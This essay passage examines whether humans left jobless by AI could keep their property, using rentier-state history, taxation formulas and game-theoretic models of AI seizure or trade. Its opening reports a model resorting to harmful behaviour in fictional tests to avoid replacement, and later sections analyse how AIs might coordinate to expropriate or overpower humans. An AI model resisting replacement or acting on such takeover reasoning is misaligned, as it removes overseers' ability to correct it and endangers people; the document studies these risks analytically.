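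Retirement policy could still affect how much AIs mind becoming obsolete. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 resorted to harmful behaviour to avoid replacement when it had no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes to prevent this partly by making retirement less threatening and training models to view it more positively. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that older Claude models are often strongly averse to their own retirement and that newer ones are much less so, but suggests that the newer ones may have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Assadi's argument depends on AIs caring what happens to them once they are obsolete, so a model that calmly accepts replacement, though safer for the company replacing it, has less reason to defend the property of anyone else who is no longer useful.

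## Votes, relatives and norms when AIs do the work

AIs may have little selfish reason to protect people who cannot work, but this matters less if humans still run the government. The debate over AI and property often merges two situations. In the first, humans govern and AIs are property or tools. Most people have lost their jobs, and the danger comes from governments and AI owners, who no longer need most people's labour. In the second, AIs own property, run the police and decide which laws to enforce, and the danger comes from the AIs.

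A human official considering cutting pensions will grow old, probably has parents, and learned as a child that robbing old people is wrong. None of this has to be true of an AI. Control could also pass from humans to AIs without a coup, if officials and managers handed over one decision after another because the AIs made better decisions.

### Governments that no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern states treat their citizens tolerably well largely because they need them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence gives citizens more influence than voting does, but that people overlook it because voting is more visible and no state has ever done without its citizens' work. They suggest that this dependence helped to turn South Korea and Taiwan into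 democracies, about two generations after authoritarian governments there began to invest in education.

AI could end this dependence. If most income comes from machines, taxes on workers will bring in little. Even dictators have so far needed thousands of people willing to carry out their orders, but if machines can guard buildings and break up demonstrations, a government need not worry that its soldiers will refuse to fire on their neighbours.

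Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxes reduce taxable work. US workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. If ε is 0.5 and their share of income falls to 10%, the most the government can raise from them falls from 46% of national income to less than 10%.

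The government might still have enough money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) presents a model in which automation raises tax receipts through growth, though by less than it raises output. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models that each country could collect from the people who use AI there. They want governments to pass it soon, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens. But a government that depended on such a tax would have most reason to please the companies that paid it.

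Sharing out the money would not fully solve the problem either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on state payments depend on the state more than it depends on them. The payments would give the government more power over its citizens at a time when they were losing influence over it.

History gives this argument some support. French voters won heavy taxes on the rich only when the government needed soldiers, and Hitler halted the gassing of patients when he needed the support of Catholic troops and workers. On the other hand, the economy already does not need retirees' work, and even dictatorships have kept paying many of them. But retirees have working children and neighbours who could object on their behalf, and under full automation the children would be out of work too.

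Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, in which every feedback loop makes things worse. Jedlička expects people to organise and fight over AI because of what they think is coming, possibly long before it arrives. This seems right about the early years, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. But the opposition might still lose, and a movement that started only after machines had taken over most jobs would have much less leverage.

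### How oil states treat their citizens

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work, usually oil sales. Political scientists call them rentier states. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), AI could make every industry resemble resource extraction, because anyone with capital could rent AI workers and produce wealth without human labour.

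Writers on AI sometimes overstate how badly oil states treat people. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". Venezuela has had mass poverty since its economy collapsed in the 2010s, but the claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where life expectancy is nearly 80 and citizens get free schooling and health care.

The Gulf monarchies have shared oil money with their citizens for decades without taxing their personal incomes, although Oman plans to start taxing high earners in 2028. In Kuwait, about four in five citizens with jobs work for the state. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost 90% of the population and do nearly all the work in private companies. They can rarely become citizens and usually have to leave when they stop working. The people whose labour these economies need most therefore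 have the weakest claims on them, so something other than usefulness must protect the citizens' incomes.

Gulf citizens are probably protected partly because their rulers have reason to fear them, since they serve in the army and police and could revolt. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Rulers would have much less to fear if machines could police a country without human help.

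Gulf citizens also have little say over what they receive. In 2020, after the oil price collapsed, the Saudi government stopped a monthly allowance for public employees and tripled the sales tax to 15%. In May 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. The government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. It let many of these women keep their social benefits, but the women are no longer entitled to them as citizens.

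Norway's citizens have much firmer claims. The government puts its oil and gas revenue into a fund worth over $350,000 per resident and aims to spend only about 3% of it a year. People who have lived in Norway long enough get a minimum pension even if they never had a job. But Norway had elections, courts and an income tax long before anyone found oil there in 1969. The government also still depends on its citizens, since most adults work and the fund pays for only about a quarter of the state budget. Norway is therefore evidence that a democracy can share a windfall well, but it doesn't show how a democracy would treat people it did not need.

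Equatorial Guinea, where the same president has ruled since 1979, is the clearest example of neglect. Oil made it one of the richest countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Yet according to the World Bank's *Poverty & Equity Brief* (2025), 50.7% of the population was poor by the national standard in 2022, and the government spent less than 2% of national income on health and education combined. Households spent nearly a tenth of their budgets on schooling and health care, and 31% of people lacked safe water.

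Even in Equatorial Guinea, "abject poverty" would exaggerate most people's condition, since only 8.8% lived on less than $3 a day. By a higher standard of $8.30 a day, 58.1% were poor in 2022 and 61% in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea*. In Malabo, then the capital, the 2022 rate was 36%, compared with 63–66% elsewhere. Rulers may look after the people who live close enough to threaten them, though capitals are richer than the countryside almost everywhere.

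Money explains some of the contrast with the Gulf. Equatorial Guinea's income per head fell by more than half between 2014 and 2024 as oil revenue declined. But a country with little money can still choose what to spend it on, and the World Bank's *From Wealth to Inclusion* (2025) concludes that growth would not reverse the rise in poverty without direct support for households.

A government that does not need its people can therefore neglect them, but often does not. The Gulf states are the most relevant comparison for humans who lost their jobs to AI. Their example is fairly encouraging about income and discouraging about everything else. Even the evidence on income has a serious weakness, because Gulf rulers still rely on human soldiers.

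### What votes would be worth

As long as humans govern, elections could protect people without jobs. Nearly everyone would be in a position like that of pensioners, so the median voter would gain from a tax on the owners of AI. But in peacetime, voters have been much better at keeping benefits they already had than at taking large fortunes. This is a reason to start any general income payment while most people still have jobs and can strike.

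Votes could also lose their effect without anyone abolishing them. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AIs which laws to pass, have AIs write them, and then ask AIs what the laws mean. Humans would still be electing politicians who decide very little.

If AIs held power, humans could still hold elections, but the results would matter only if the AIs running the police and the payment systems carried them out, and voting alone would not make them do so.

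AIs might also get the vote. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), unionised robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon do almost all valuable work, and humans become a minority of voters with little political power. A participant in the forum debate over AI and human property imagined 8 billion humans among 8 trillion AIs, which would give humans about 0.1% of the votes.

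A commenter on Hanson's blog post *Chalmers Reply #2* suggested that such a majority, 100 trillion AIs, might vote to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would supply it free for life to everyone who already needed it and charge later arrivals the market price. The example is far-fetched, but governments have often cut pensions and benefits in the same way, sparing current recipients and leaving the loss to people too young to object.

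Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, but they oppose letting AIs copy themselves without oversight, partly because AIs could soon outnumber humans. If AIs could vote, unlimited copying would let one AI cast a million votes.

They also point out that people can be fairly secure without votes. Foreign companies and immigrants cannot vote in most American elections, yet the government seldom taxes them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because it would then lose the benefits of dealing with them. Humans outvoted by AIs could be safe for the same reason, but only if the AIs benefited from dealing with them.

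### Relatives, trained affection and norms

AIs have no human parents or children. Relatives have protected people without power by using their own power. A disabled child with equally powerless parents would have lost most of that protection.

Some people hope that AIs can be trained to care for humans as relatives do. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, suggested building something like maternal instincts into AIs, because a baby controlling its mother is the only familiar case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. This may be possible, since strong care among humans does not always require shared genes. In African surveys, adopted children were nearly as likely to be in school as the household head's own children.

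Maintaining that care over many generations of AIs would be harder. Evolution maintains parental love because parents who neglect their children leave fewer descendants. Neglecting humans would not leave an AI with fewer successors, and might leave it with more if the neglect saved money. Developers can correct for this while they decide which AIs to build, but not once AIs design their successors without them.

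The outcome also depends on whom the AIs care about. A company might sell AIs that are devoted to their owners, which would leave someone with no money without an AI to speak for them. A public AI guardian could represent such people, but someone would need to check its accounts. The City of London had no such check when it spent the inheritances of orphans in its care.

Norms might carry over better than kinship, because AIs learn from human writing, most of which assumes that robbing the helpless is wrong. Humans would also do fairly well by the usual criteria for who deserves help, since they would not be to blame for being less capable than machines and they would have built the first AIs. But they would do badly on the criterion of identity, because AIs might regard them as outsiders.

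A norm can also survive while people make exceptions to it, as some Tanzanian families did when they accused old women of witchcraft in bad years. Kulveit and colleagues argue that beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with those people, but that AIs could remove this limit by spreading beliefs that harm humans without any humans holding them. Whether norms protected humans would then depend on how well the AIs' training lasted, and humans would have no independent way to enforce those norms.

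### Legal title and the price of land

As long as humans govern, courts can keep protecting property much as they do now. The greater risk is that humans' economic position gradually erodes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans stay rich but own a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. AIs could cause absolute disempowerment just by outbidding humans for land, energy and raw materials.

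Suppose a retired person's income rises by 3% a year while AIs push up the price of land and everything grown on it by 10% a year. After twenty years:

1.03²⁰ ÷ 1.10²⁰ ≈ 0.27

The person's income would have risen by 80%, but it would buy only about a quarter as much land or food. They might have far better medicine and entertainment and still have trouble paying the rent.

Another commenter on Hanson's post added that a little hyperinflation could make all of humanity's old wealth disappear. Hyperinflation can wipe out savings held in money, as it did in Germany in 1923, but not shares or land. Humans could protect themselves from inflation by asking for fixed quantities of food or energy, as Swedish farmers asked for barrels of grain, but they would still need courts to enforce the claim. AIs would be most likely to run such courts if they needed them to settle disputes with one another.

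### Whether AIs could organise a seizure

The young have several reasons not to rob the old. The participant who imagined 8 trillion AIs thought that only one of these reasons, the difficulty of organising, might also restrain AIs, and only for a short time.

Instead of seizing property, AIs could vote for a tax on land or other property so high that anyone without wages had to sell. If a person's land earned 4% of its value each year and the tax was 6%, the owner would have to sell about 2% of it annually and would lose half in 34 years. An AI with a job could pay the same tax out of its wages. Because the tax would apply to everyone, it would frighten other owners much less than openly expropriating humans, although AIs that hoped to live on rents would still have a reason to oppose it.

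Another participant replied that agents settle on firm property rules when nobody knows who will be strongest later, provided they dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. The first participant objected that this depends on how risk-averse AIs are and how much they specialise, which the reply had not specified.

The reply explains well why AIs would want secure property among themselves. But it still extends to humans only if AIs find it hard to agree on a rule that leaves humans out.

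People find it hard to organise a plot partly because they cannot trust one another. If each of 20 plotters independently has a 5% chance of reporting the others, the plot has only about a 36% chance of staying secret. If the plotters are 20 copies of one AI that all decide alike, the chance is 95%. This similarity would help humans if the AI were loyal, because every copy would refuse to join. A world with many different AIs would be more like the human case, and probably safer for human owners than one with a single dominant system.

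### Paying the next generation to be loyal

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposed relying on contracts instead of affection. He was replying to a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers on how humans could stay safe among machines much more intelligent than they are. Chalmers's ideal was an AI that would provably always have good values and build only successors that shared them. Hanson thought it would be far easier to enforce contracts for retirement and inheritance. Each older generation could save for its later years and pay younger generations to keep particular loyalties.

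Hanson argued that if courts enforced such contracts simply, consistently and for everyone, the contracts would become deeply rooted in legal practice. Later generations would then hesitate to break them for fear of unsettling other contracts. He admitted that this would not work in every scenario but said it had many successful precedents. Medieval and Nordic peasants did buy care in old age in roughly this way.

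The difficulty is that the fee has to compete with theft. Suppose an AI looks after a retired person's fund of 100, which earns 5% a year, for an annual fee of 1. At the same rate of interest, all its future fees are worth 20 today:

1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

The AI would gain 80 more by taking the fund than by keeping its promise. It will keep the promise only if it expects theft to cost it at least that much in fines or lost business. A fee of 4 would reduce the extra gain from theft to 20, but leave the retired person only 1 a year to live on.

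Part of the deterrent could be that other customers might leave a dishonest AI. Filan made a similar point to Salib in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, another episode of the AXRP podcast. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot in the economy, but said it works best in small communities where people deal with each other repeatedly, and that large economies also need courts. Loyalty contracts might therefore strengthen a legal system that AIs already wanted to keep, but they are unlikely to create one.

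### Trading with AIs

Humans would be in a stronger position if they still had something to sell. Salib and Goldstein assign payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma they expect between humans and AIs without legal rights. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if both hold back. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

A treaty would not help, because the winner of a war would leave no court where the loser could sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as a promise to supply computing time in return for a vaccine, so Salib and Goldstein would give AIs legal rights, including the right to sue for damage. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges a side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

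This calculation treats an exchange in the distant future as being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade has a total value of only 3,000:

3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

An AI would then do better to attack humans who were holding back. The same calculation applies if there is a 0.1% chance after each exchange that humans will have nothing more to offer. The figures are illustrative, but they show that trade keeps the peace only if both sides expect it to continue for a very long time.

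Salib and Goldstein think this is possible even if AIs become better than humans at everything. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. This would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant, Betty, $300 to do it, even though Betty takes twice as long. AIs might hire humans for the same reason if their scarcest resource were computer chips, which people can live without. But if it were energy, an AI would gain more by taking the energy people need and letting them starve.

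The rights would not protect humans who had nothing to trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs' best strategy would then be to seize what humans owned. Humans could still sell their land and minerals, but only once. The argument therefore mainly gives a reason to think that humans might remain useful, and does little to show how they could be safe if they were not. If only some people could do work that AIs wanted, the others would depend on them for support, as retirees and children depend on workers now.

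Salib also told Filan that the argument does not cover an AI so powerful that it has nothing to fear from a war with humans. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could make war more damaging to AIs by preparing to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. This would give humans some leverage even if they had no work. Like the Gulf citizens' ability to revolt, that leverage would last only until the stronger side found a way to remove it.

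### The conditions compared

| Condition | Strength in the past | What it depended on | If humans govern and AIs are tools | If AIs hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting to grow old | Moderate; better at keeping pensions than at starting them | Later generations continuing to pay | Partly holds; the rich have little need of a shared pension | Holds only if AIs expect to become obsolete while owning property |
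| Votes | Moderate; widened pensions more than they raised spending | Officials who carry out the result | Holds while elected politicians really decide | Fails unless AIs choose to obey, or need human consent |
| Legal form | Strong in normal times, weak in crises | Independent courts, a debtor able to pay and stable money | Mostly holds, but rising prices could erode claims | Holds only if AIs use the same law among themselves and cannot easily exclude humans |
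| Wealth and influence | Strong, except in mass wars and revolutions | Officials and courts that respected ownership | Holds for owners of AI, but not for people with little property | Weakens as the human share of wealth shrinks |
| Relatives | Strong for many individuals, limited against a determined state | Relatives with money, votes or standing | Weakens, because most relatives lose their jobs too | Fails unless training creates affection that lasts |
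| Shared beliefs | Moderate; exceptions are common when support is costly | People seeing the group as blameless and as part of their community | Mostly holds | Uncertain; depends on what AIs learn and pass on |
| Being needed or feared | Strong | Governments that rely on human workers and soldiers | Fails once machines can do both jobs | Holds only while humans can trade with AIs or do them serious damage |
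| Difficulty of organising a seizure | Moderate | Plotters who distrust each other and fear being next | Mostly holds | Uncertain; stronger among many different AIs than among copies of one |
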